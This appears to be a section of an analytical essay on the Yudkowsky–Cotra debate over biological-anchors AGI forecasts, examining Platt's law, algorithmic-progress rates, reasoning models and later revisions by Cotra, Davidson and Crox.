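Yudkowsky also has a more general reason for suspicion. He credits Charles Platt with the observation that any forecast of strong AI places it thirty years after the forecast is made. If Y is the year in which somebody makes a forecast and D is the date they give, Platt's law is

D = Y + 30

Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of about 2050, 30 years later. Astral Codex Ten reports the median as 2052, which is a less exact match, but two years hardly matter for a rule of this kind.

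Yudkowsky's other example is the writer Vernor Vinge, who told a NASA audience in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge cited Platt in the same speech, and Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose thirty years as a joke at his own expense. Vinge said more carefully that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The year 2030 hasn't passed, and Yudkowsky doesn't count that forecast as a failure.

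Kokotajlo suggested testing Platt's law on a collection of forecasts assembled by AI Impacts, a research project. Matthew Barnett drew the law's line on a chart of the data and thought it fitted well enough for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed. He expected that a trend line fitted to the data would differ noticeably from Platt's, and would put the median for a forecast made in 2020 more than thirty years away.

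Barnett then ran the regression and agreed with Karnofsky on this point. He noted that ordinary least squares, the method he had used, is very sensitive to outliers, so a few people who expect AI centuries from now can shift the line. When he removed every date after 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary, the fit looked better and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the data were reasonable only from 1994 onwards, and saw a median of about 35 years in that period. He added that the mix of people in the sample had changed over time.

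These results support a loose version of the law, in which forecasters usually say "a few decades". They don't establish that the predicted date recedes by a year every year, which would be the embarrassing pattern. If everyone had always predicted 2040, forecasts from 1995, 2005 and 2015 would be 45, 35 and 25 years ahead, with a median of 35, although nobody had moved the date. Only the slope of the line distinguishes the two patterns. Removing dates after 2100 distorts that slope, because somebody writing in 1960 could then look 140 years ahead and somebody writing in 2010 only 90.

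The OpenPhil character claims that Cotra's method passes a test of this kind, because it would have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years as well. In 1990, it would have put the date sixty years away. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have obtained this answer without hindsight. He says that someone looking back can choose from a thousand trends, and he doesn't remember people predicting what AI would look like in 2020. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he thinks forecasters in 1990 didn't have enough information for estimates like Cotra's to make much sense. The backtest may show that her equations are stable over time, but a forecaster in 1990 would have had little reason to choose them.

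### Does the argument need the law?

Kokotajlo thought it mattered a lot whether Platt's law was true. He understood Yudkowsky to be arguing that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce almost any date, and that unconscious bias had led to the answer of thirty years. If forecasters typically said ten years or sixty, there would be less reason to suspect such bias.

Adam Shimi called Platt's law probably the least important topic in the dialogue. He noted that Yudkowsky mentions Platt only six times in about 20,000 words, and has the OpenPhil character reproach him for the remark about adjustable inputs, as if it were unfair. Shimi said that every argument about knowledge and computation would remain if the law were deleted.

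Shimi is right about those arguments, which would apply equally if Cotra's answer had been fifty years. But Yudkowsky takes the law more seriously than Shimi acknowledges. Near the end of the dialogue, he says that its continued accuracy is part of his "actual sense of indignation at this whole affair". So Kokotajlo is right that the law matters to the historical charge.

Even a perfect law would prove less than Yudkowsky's indignation suggests. Let S be the event that a forecaster says "thirty years". How much S should change the odds that AGI will come early rather than late depends on the ratio

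Pr(S | early) / Pr(S | late)

If forecasters would say "thirty years" whether AGI is near or far, the probability of hearing that forecast is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. Hearing the forecast should then leave the listener's odds unchanged. That is a good reason to ignore the forecast, but it doesn't support expecting AGI sooner.

### Yudkowsky's own forecast

Yudkowsky has also made a forecast that failed. In 1999, at nineteen, he thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself far beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He mentions this only because Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft of the dialogue, thought he should acknowledge it.

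He doesn't want to argue from his own early forecast, because he dislikes people who get something wrong in their youth and then assume that nobody else could do better. He also gives his younger self some credit for making a prediction that could plainly fail, instead of using a wide distribution to make a bad estimate hard to disprove.

It is reasonable to say that one teenager's mistake doesn't show what other people can do, but the same reasoning limits how much Moravec's mistake, if he made one, can show about Cotra. Yudkowsky would answer that Moravec and Cotra share a method. Elsewhere in the dialogue he does count his own forecast among that method's failures, though he jokingly asks readers to ignore it. His forecast also bears on his belief that AGI will probably come well before 2050, because he keeps his model private and readers have to judge the belief partly by his record.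 Christiano thought Moravec's 1988 view looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's view ten years later.

### Early errors and a late forecast

Yudkowsky reads Moravec as predicting 2010, and he himself predicted 2020 after hoping for 2005. Both forecasts were too early, so someone who learnt only from them would move Cotra's date later. The 2006 calculation would support an earlier date, since Yudkowsky thinks it greatly overestimated the computation needed, but its author gave no date that has yet proved too late. Past dates therefore do little to support Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's forecast is too late. Karnofsky's caution also favours later dates. He thinks he and Cotra would have given a later date than Moravec if they had spoken to him in 1990, because they would have applied the same burden of proof then as now.

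Karnofsky nevertheless found Moravec's forecast impressive, even taking it as 2010 to 2020. He judged it against most people's instinct that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored, and against the difficulty of dating any technology decades ahead when nobody has a plan for building it. He inferred from the dialogue that Yudkowsky's median lay between 2025 and 2040, and thought Moravec would have done extremely well if that median proved right. More generally, he thought "a few decades" had been a good forecast for the last few decades, so the resemblance of Cotra's forecast to earlier ones did not count against it.

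This reply works better with Yudkowsky's dates than with Karnofsky's own. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of "thirty years" made in 1995 was ten years early, and one made in 2005 was exactly right. If it arrives in 2060, Karnofsky's median, those forecasts were 35 and 25 years early. But if AGI arrives in 2035, Cotra's forecast of thirty years from 2020 was fifteen years too late.

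## Can better methods be counted as cheaper computation?

Cotra models better methods as a reduction in the computation needed for a fixed task, with the required FLOP halving every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that any such reduction can represent the growth of knowledge. If he is right, measuring the halving rate more carefully won't fix the model.

### The backtest

If the discount applies to the future, it should apply to the past as well. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky works out what Cotra's rate implies about systems that already existed in 2021:

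- Without the transformer (the 2017 network design behind every GPT model) or any later technique, researchers could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its computation.
- With the technology of 2006, they could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.
- With the technology of 2006, they could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times the computation.

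If the requirement halves every *h* years, reproducing a result with methods that are *n* years older takes

2^(n/h)

times as much computation. Over the 15 years from 2006 to 2021, a halving time of three years gives a factor of 32, and two years gives 181. Yudkowsky's 50 corresponds to about 2.7 years.

Yudkowsky thinks these implications are plainly false. A neural network learns by passing corrections back from its output through each layer, and in 2006 the corrections tended to vanish or explode on the way. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were just starting to publish a way around this by training the layers separately first, to give the whole network a better starting point. Even then, Yudkowsky recalls, a dozen layers would have been too many. Fifty times more computation would not have solved that problem.

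The OpenPhil character objects that the model fits the past very well. Yudkowsky asks how, but leaves the answer blank, candidly noting that he can't predict what Open Philanthropy would say. His own character says he is unconvinced anyway, so Yudkowsky rejects a defence without having stated it.

In the comments, Kokotajlo asked for the missing answer. He guessed that Open Philanthropy would describe the halving time as an average, with much faster progress on some tasks. Such an average could be consistent with the Go example if other tasks had improved slowly enough. But it would be of little use for forecasting TAI unless there were some reason to think TAI was a typical task.

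### What a team could do in a given year

Cotra replied with a definition. Suppose that in year Y a team of good researchers, about as large as AlphaGo's, starts a project to solve task T. The team has two to five years. It can buy unlimited computation, data and low-skilled labour at that year's prices, even if the bill comes to more money than exists in the world. The technical difficulty of T in year Y is the cost of the cheapest plan that the team could find in that time. The compute requirement is the computation that the plan would buy:

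R(T, Y) = M(T, Y) × Q(Y)

where M is the money the plan spends on computation and Q is FLOP per dollar.

She admitted that the definition was convoluted and said it was the best she had managed after about ten hours of thought. She wanted it to reflect that nobody can turn computation into a working system instantly, while keeping the idea that the computation needed for a task falls over time.

Cotra's definition changes what the backtest has to show. Yudkowsky imagines people in 2006 who can use only that year's methods, but the team Cotra imagines can spend years inventing new ones. With unlimited computation, it could try every promising idea at full scale, and it might well discover how to train deep networks before the rest of the field did.

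However, extra research time alone doesn't justify her rate. If a team starting in 2006 reaches the field's actual 2011 level, and a team starting in 2015 reaches its 2020 level, their methods are still nine years apart. The definition weakens the backtest only if unlimited computation would have helped the earlier team more than the later one. That is plausible, because computation was scarcer in 2006 and researchers could run fewer experiments, but it can't be tested.

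Cotra thought a good team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with "somewhat more compute", and AlphaGo several years earlier with "significantly more". She was unsure how much more, and she didn't defend Yudkowsky's exact ratios.

She had also considered breakthroughs, which the backtest leaves out. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she distinguishes them from steady improvements and says they can take the difficulty of a task from "impossible" to "broadly feasible". Training deep networks looks like a breakthrough in this sense. But her calculation allows for no breakthrough this century if TAI requires more computation than the evolution anchor, which is the case where one would matter most.

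### Methods that stop improving with scale

Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar objection to Shulman's view that hardware had driven most progress in AI. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic way for a chess program to search through moves, could match AlphaGo if given a reasonable amount of extra computation. She also asked whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that answered from scripts, could compete with GPT-3 at any size.

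The alignment researcher Mark Xu answered with a model in which every algorithm has a range of computation that it can use well, beyond which more computation helps very little. He suggested that within an old algorithm's range, a new one may be only about ten times as efficient, and that its main advantage is a range that extends much further. He cited graphs in which LSTMs, an older kind of language network, fall behind transformers as models grow.

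Xu then divides the credit between algorithms and hardware. If a new algorithm does the same work with a tenth of the computation, that tenfold saving is algorithmic progress. If it also keeps improving with extra computation that would have been wasted on the old algorithm, he counts the further improvement mostly as hardware progress. By this accounting, hardware can be responsible for most of the gains even though the old algorithms could never have produced them.

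To see how the accounting works, suppose an old method gains one point of performance for every tenfold increase in computation up to 10²⁰ FLOP. Beyond that, each further point takes ten orders of magnitude more computation. A new method starts one point ahead and hasn't yet reached its limit.

| Performance | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 10 times |
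| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10 times |
| 21 | 10³⁰ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ times |
| 22 | 10⁴⁰ | 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ times |

At 15 or 20 points, the better method gives a modest and stable saving in computation. At 22 points, the saving is so large that nobody could run the old method with enough computation to match it. Cotra's assumption of a steady saving and Yudkowsky's disbelief about Go could therefore both be right, at different levels of performance.

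Kosoy pointed out that Xu's model requires researchers to find a suitable new algorithm soon after the computation for it becomes available. Otherwise progress would stall at the limit of the old algorithm until they found one. She also found it suspicious that performance would follow one smooth curve across very different algorithms.

She thought that the model, if it holds, might turn the biological anchors into upper bounds. Assuming evolution had no access to algorithms beyond human reach, researchers who always find the best algorithm for their computation should match a brain once they have as much computation as biology used, or earlier if evolution's algorithm was poor. But the bound depends on which biological quantity counts. Computers had passed Moravec's figure for running a brain without producing human-level AI, the lifetime anchor implies a very early date, and the evolution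 anchor implies a late one. Cotra puts the most weight on networks trained with modern algorithms, but Xu's model gives no reason to expect those algorithms to remain in use until TAI.

Xu replied that the forecast could express the requirement in 2020 FLOP and convert later computation into that unit. Even if today's algorithms reach their limits, the next ones may improve on them by a predictable ratio. He conceded that the original estimate could be badly wrong, much as an estimate in watts might have been in 1950.

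Kosoy then asked what "2020 FLOP" could mean if no realistic amount of computation would produce TAI with 2020 algorithms. A forecaster could extend the curve of performance against computation beyond the limits of any existing algorithm, but would then need to know where TAI lies on that curve. She asked whether anybody had a "real life elo" for AI and for people, like the Elo ratings that predict how often one chess player beats another.

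Kokotajlo distinguished what the unit means from how much computation is needed. He thought Cotra's report explained the unit, and he pointed to his thought experiment with 10³⁵ FLOP for the amount. He also agreed that the neural-network anchors deserved less weight than Cotra gave them, and said he used her framework without relying on those anchors.

Cotra's definition answers Kosoy's question about meaning. A team with unlimited money can look for methods other than enlarging GPT, and if it finds nothing better it can try to rerun evolution, so the requirement in 2020 FLOP may be finite even if GPT has a hard limit. But this reply supports the evolution anchor much better than the neural-network anchors, which depend on one particular kind of training continuing to work up to the size of a brain.

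### Chess on old and new machines

Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison, because people can still run old programs on new machines. One commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* used tests by a researcher named Hippke to compare Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a strong program from 2016. The comparison was meant to cover only computation during play, so the commenter avoided later versions of Stockfish that contain a neural network, which takes a lot of computation to train.

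With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on computation than the winner did. With modern hardware, the reduction would have been far more than 1,000-fold. At the 1995 level of performance, hardware therefore contributed more than software, although investment in software had grown much faster. A 50-fold reduction over 21 years is a halving about every 3.7 years, which is slower than the rate Cotra assumed.

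The order reverses at the 2015 level of play. Old programs improve so slowly with extra computation that they practically can't reach modern strength, so better software is indispensable. This pattern, shown in the invented table, means that software's contribution has no single value even for one game.

Charlie Steiner sketched the same pattern as an equation. Eyeballing Hippke's graph and ignoring constants, he supposed that

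Elo = ln(ln C) + t

where C is computation and *t* is time, which stands in for better software. If computation grows as C = eᵗ, then Elo = ln t + t, and it rises at the rate

1/t + 1

The first term comes from hardware and shrinks, while the second comes from software and stays the same. Hardware matters more before *t* = 1, and software matters more afterwards. Steiner warned that other problems might behave differently.

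Steiner and Shulman also disagreed about how far software depends on hardware. Shulman argued that new algorithms don't work well on old machines, which suggests that programmers spend much of their effort adapting to new hardware. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beats older chess programs given equal resources, except on computers too old to have enough memory to load it. He thought advances in software might change the amount of hardware needed for AGI by more than twenty orders of magnitude, and that they were much harder to predict than advances in hardware.

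Forecasting TAI resembles the comparison at the 2015 level, because no system from 2020 came close to TAI's performance. A discount measured on a task the field has already mastered will probably be too small for one it hasn't. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research also found faster progress on hard AI tasks than on the old image-recognition test behind Cotra's rate. But a large discount doesn't by itself mean an early date. In the invented example, the new method saves a factor of 10¹⁹ at 22 points only because the old method would have needed an absurd 10⁴⁰ FLOP. If Cotra raised her discount for this reason, she would also have to raise her estimate of the 2020 requirement.

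### Yudkowsky's technical predictions

Yudkowsky wrote that an enlarged GPT would stall, perhaps behaving "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". He had to imagine GPT-4, because OpenAI didn't release it until fifteen months later.

Nobody is known to have trained the exact GPT architecture at the size Cotra calculated for a brain. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, is one of the closest public tests, because Meta kept to a fairly standard transformer. It has 405 billion parameters, about 700 times fewer than Cotra's network, and Meta reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4. That result shows that the design can reach roughly the level Yudkowsky named, but not whether a larger model of the same design would surpass it.

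Newer systems have gone much further. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. But companies have changed both the architecture and the training since GPT-3, so this progress doesn't refute a prediction about the unchanged design. It does show that Cotra's critics couldn't safely infer a stall in deep learning from a possible stall in GPT. Karnofsky's expectation in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that something fairly close to GPT would be a strong contender, has held up better so far.

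Yudkowsky did worse on mixture-of-experts, his example of a route that needs less computation. He said it was "not my mainline prediction" that the technique would succeed, but it has since become a standard way to build large language models.

A conventional, or dense, network uses nearly all its parameters on every piece of text. In a mixture-of-experts network, many of the layers contain a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses on any one piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each piece of text.

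Mixture-of-experts changes the usual ratio between parameters and computation per subjective second, which Cotra uses to infer the number of parameters. If a network like DeepSeek-V3 were as good as a dense one with 671 billion parameters, and learnt from the same number of examples, it would cut the training computation by a factor of about 18. In Cotra's model, where the computation required halves every two and a half years, a saving that large would take about ten years. The real saving is smaller, because a dense network of the same total size would usually perform better.

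The technique also differs from the one Yudkowsky described. He imagined engineers training slices of a brain separately and with fewer examples. Modern developers usually train the experts together and save computation mainly by using less of it on each example. So he identified a useful technique, though he doubted it, and was partly wrong about how it would help. His more general prediction, that something would reduce the computation needed, didn't depend on either detail.

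His prediction that AGI in 2040 would come by a route unknown to Cotra is still untested. The systems of 2026 are recognisable descendants of those of 2021, which fits what he expected if AGI came early, but we can't infer from this which methods would produce AGI in 2040.

### Has there been a new paradigm?

Reasoning models are the best candidate. Developers give a language model trained to predict text problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions or programs that must pass tests. The model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024.

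These models usually do better if they write for longer, so their developers can improve performance by using more computation when the model answers (test-time compute) as well as during training. Cotra's anchors concern training, and her formula has no term for the computation a finished model uses to answer.

Reasoning models look like the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way". He listed earlier paradigms by where they use computation. Chess programs used it when they ran, and deep learning moved most of it into a huge training phase. Reasoning models move some of it back to running the model. They also make Cotra's requirement less definite, because two copies of the same trained model can perform quite differently if one uses more computation when it runs.

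However, a reasoning model is still a neural network, usually a transformer, and its developers train it by gradient descent. DeepMind had already combined neural networks with reinforcement learning in AlphaGo and AlphaStar, so the main techniques weren't new in 2021. Yudkowsky considered a working version of mixture-of-experts to be "very much within the deep learning paradigm", and reasoning models seem to belong there too.

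He added, however, that even such a "relatively small paradigm shift" would upset Cotra's calculation if it reduced the computation needed by more than half in two years. Astral Codex Ten puts the gain from better methods at about threefold a year, well above that threshold. This doesn't settle the dispute, because if the gains act like a larger discount on computation, Cotra can enter a larger number and keep her equations. Yudkowsky's argument requires gains that no discount could describe.

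Such savings are hard to recognise because their apparent size depends on which method is used as the unit of measurement. If each doubling of computation with a new method improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase does today, researchers measuring it in units of the old method would see an enormous increase in effective compute. Researchers who had always used the new method might see only modest improvements in its efficiency. Researchers can nearly always express a better result as a multiple of old computation by extending the old method's performance curve. A multiple that stayed stable across tasks and scales would support Cotra's treatment, while one that kept growing with difficulty would support Yudkowsky's.

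Scott Alexander had understood Yudkowsky to predict a change like the invention of the aeroplane, which went from impossible to possible between 1900 and 1920. In Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, he concluded that "no such shift has occurred". He found only two abrupt changes of pace in the history of AI. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew when she made her forecast, and METR's time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, with the arrival of test-time compute. Alexander thought the second change was interesting but probably too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

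A rough conversion suggests that the gain from reasoning models is small but not negligible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year, close to the rate Alexander reports, and that each tenfold increase produces a year of horizon growth at the old pace. The faster pace is then equivalent to an extra 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year, or about 2.4 over two years. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later gave a doubling time of four months, which would roughly halve the extra amount. One or two orders of magnitude would move Cotra's date by a few years, so Alexander is probably right that reasoning models don't explain most of her error.

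He nevertheless thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AGI before 2050, because Yudkowsky's argument worked either way. Deep learning might succeed quickly, in which case AGI would come early. If it looked as though deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better. For example, if deep learning has a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and a new paradigm has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

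1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 65%

Alexander concluded that events had followed the first path. This supports the argument's structure, but Karnofsky had used the same structure to defend Cotra's date as a soft upper bound. It gives less support to Yudkowsky's technical judgement, because he had put more emphasis on new paradigms and had doubted that GPT would get much further.

Alexander's verdict is also provisional, since he gave it while AGI was still in the future. If current methods stall before reaching AGI, its arrival date will depend on how soon somebody finds a replacement.

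## What the model says when its inputs are measured again

Since 2020, Cotra and two other forecasters have revised or extended her model, and all got earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson got about 2043 with a version in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements into Davidson's version and got about 2030. Astral Codex Ten blames Cotra's late date mainly on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. That explains a lot of the error, but Cotra and Crox also lowered their estimates of how much computation AI would need, a quantity nobody has measured.

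### Cotra's own revision

In her 2022 update, Cotra gave TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had previously given 15% for 2036, so her odds for that year had tripled. She listed seven reasons, roughly in order of importance:

- She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If that made research ten times faster, an advance that would have taken ten years would take one.
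- She had expected TAI to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which would probably require training with slow feedback. An AI that writes machine-learning code might not need this ability.
- She gave more weight to simply enlarging a language model to about the size of a brain. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, compared with about one second for a language model.
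- Profitable AI would attract more research money, and early systems might automate parts of the research, so hardware and algorithms would improve faster than their past trends.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale. She had already expected this, so it changed her view only modestly.
- Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.
- A dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated.

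Of Cotra's changes, only the one to the price of computation corrects a measurement error. Under her original inputs, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year after 2025 (1.32 from cheaper computation, 1.41 from spending and 1.3 from algorithms). At that pace, a tenfold difference in compute moves the forecast by about two and a half years. Much of the rest of the ten-year shift comes from her new view of what a transformative model would have to do.

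A reader had heard that newer data suggested algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, and asked Cotra whether she still assumed it took two and a half years. Her seven reasons did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress.

One discovery pushed Cotra's date later. In 2022, researchers training a model called Chinchilla found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed it grew with the 0.8 power of that number. She sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter means more computation.

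Commenters found it strange that Chinchilla, a more efficient way to train models, should delay TAI. It does so if the forecaster assumes that TAI needs a brain-sized network, because training a network of that size properly now takes more compute. But reaching a given level of performance takes less compute, so someone who doubts that assumption should treat Chinchilla as a reason to expect TAI sooner.

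### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson built his model while working for Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He replaced Cotra's steady trends in hardware and algorithms with equations from economics in which progress depends on how much people spend on research. In his model, AI also does some of the research before it can do all of it.

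To model this, he estimated how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them. His best guess was 10,000 times more. He expected AI at the 20% point to already be making AI research 1.3 to 1.8 times faster.

Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, about ten times the middle of Cotra's distribution. He still forecast an earlier date than Cotra because progress in his model speeds up as AGI approaches. Astral Codex Ten reports that the median moved from 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives about 2040 for the original model. The two forecasts are also for slightly different events. Open Philanthropy notes that Cotra explicitly forecast TAI, whereas Davidson forecast AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks.

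Davidson mentioned an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, that algorithmic efficiency on the image-recognition task behind Cotra's rate was doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold each year. Davidson suspected that language models were improving even faster. But the original settings that Crox lists imply a gain of only about 25% a year.

### Crox's new inputs

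Crox published his revision as *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. He used Epoch AI's figures for spending, hardware and algorithms, and entered them through settings that control how fast resources flow into each activity.

| Setting in Davidson's model | Original | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the share of computing used to train AI | 55% | 150% |
| The same, once investors recognise AI's potential | 110% | 150% |
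| Yearly growth in the share of resources for hardware research | 1% | 14% |
| Yearly growth in the share of resources for software research | about 18% | 140% |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research inputs | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| FLOP needed for AGI with 2022 algorithms | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10³² |

In the software settings, research inputs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of 2.4^1.25, or about three, a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Crox puts the growth of effective compute at about 12 times a year, compared with about 2.5 times under the original settings. That is an increase from 0.40 to 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.7 times as fast, though Crox calls it five times faster.

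Astral Codex Ten writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own breakdown is less favourable to that explanation:

| Change to the model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is an average over several scenarios, including some in which growth slows. His central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, and his conservative one gives the mid-2030s.

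The growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years. To get near 2030, Crox also had to cut the requirement by a factor of 5,000. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then extrapolated from 2.5% using Davidson's guess that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP.

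He admitted that the 2.5% is "hard to ground empirically". His evidence included tests by METR in which the best models did about as well as human researchers given four hours, although the researchers improved much more with more time. He thought that any figure from 1% to 10% was reasonable, and that one outside that range would change the result substantially.

Crox starts from the ability of existing AI, which avoids Yudkowsky's objection that we can't learn from a brain what an AI will need. But the size of the remaining gap is still a guess, which Davidson based partly on how animals' behaviour varies with brain size.

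### How much the growth rate matters

Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but that it grew 10.7 times. The measured figure combines growth of 3.6 times in physical computation with 3.0 times in algorithmic efficiency. The repeated 3.6 is either a coincidence or a slip. Crox's figure of 12 is a little higher because he takes physical computation to grow four to five times a year. He notes that Epoch AI's published trends are slightly inconsistent, because its figures for spending and hardware prices multiply to 3.5 but its figure for total computation is 4.6.

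The forecast figure of 3.6 is an approximate average for the 2020s. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to jump from a few million dollars to $1 billion by 2025, and then to double every two years. Starting from GPT-3, her inputs imply growth of about 5.5 times a year until 2025 and 2.4 times a year afterwards, so growth in the 2030s is much slower than the 2020s average.

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, gaining twelve orders of magnitude takes

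years = 12 / log₁₀ g

| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Cotra's inputs after 2025 | 31.2 |
| 2.5 | Davidson's settings, according to Crox | 30.2 |
| 3.6 | Cotra and Davidson, according to Astral Codex Ten | 21.6 |
| 10.7 | Epoch AI, according to Astral Codex Ten | 11.7 |
| 12 | Epoch AI, according to Crox | 11.1 |

GPT-3 used about twelve orders of magnitude less training compute than the middle of Cotra's distribution. Developers would reach that level by about 2032 if training compute grew 10.7-fold a year, or by about 2042 if it grew 3.6-fold. Even the later date is well before her median of 2050, because she expected growth to slow after 2025.

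If the forecast was for growth of 3.6 times a year, most of the error comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Correcting only that input raises growth to about 8.3 times a year and reduces the wait from 21.6 years to 13.

### Why Cotra's rate for algorithms was too low

Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which compared six models released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 model AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, which gives the 16-month halving time. Christiano told her that an older survey of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She lengthened these estimates to a range of 2 to 3.5 years.

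Besides the lack of a benchmark to optimise for, she thought a transformative task might require separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She said many readers would want to change the adjustment, and some would adjust in the opposite direction.

The image classifiers' halving time of 16 months is a gain of 1.68 times a year, or 0.23 orders of magnitude. Cotra's 30% a year is 0.11 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's threefold gain is 0.48. Her downward adjustment of the image classifiers' rate therefore accounts for about 30% of the gap between her figure and Epoch AI's. The other 70% would have remained if she had used that rate unchanged.

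Most of the problem was the choice of task. AlexNet's accuracy was impressive in 2012 but soon became easy to match, and the simplest ways to reduce the compute needed for it ran out. An idea that mainly helps large models barely shows up in a test of how little compute a small model needs to match AlexNet. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured rate of progress varies by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

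In the same study, Hernandez and Brown had found faster improvement in some transformers and game-playing systems, a warning that Cotra's assumed rate might be too slow. Hobbhahn assumed a faster rate in 2022, with two more years of data. But Cotra's argument for caution was reasonable, and in 2020 there was very little evidence about algorithmic progress in large language models.

### Newer estimates disagree

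The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers the years 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also gain a lot from post-training, which teaches the pre-trained model to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and covers models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation so far. The computation needed for a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. One commenter on the post thought this was an overestimate but agreed that a factor of three a year was too low.

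Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, put his best guess at 6.3 times a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. Ho told him that the gain from pre-training alone had probably been somewhat below threefold in recent years, but that better methods had contributed more to recent progress overall than larger training runs had.

The next table shows how much these differences matter if physical computation grows 3.6 times a year.

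| Yearly gain from algorithms | Estimate | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra | 17.9 |
| 3.0 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 11.6 |
| 6.3 | Lifland | 8.9 |
| 16 | MIRI, low end | 6.8 |
| 60 | MIRI, high end | 5.1 |

MIRI's figures can't simply replace Cotra's, because they describe catching up to an existing model, which is easier than getting there first. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, and reach a known level of ability with less compute. The developer of the first transformative model won't have a better model to distill.

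Counting specific inventions suggests much slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits mixture-of-experts with perhaps a threefold saving, five smaller changes to the transformer and its training with less than 1.5-fold, and tricks that earlier work ignored with another twofold. Together these come to about ninefold. Progress at threefold a year would produce that in two years, but the inventions took longer to accumulate. The ninefold figure excludes other kinds of progress, such as the ability to handle long texts, which the post treats separately. It still suggests that the yearly rates include much more than improvements to the network's design.

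### Her anchors at the measured rate

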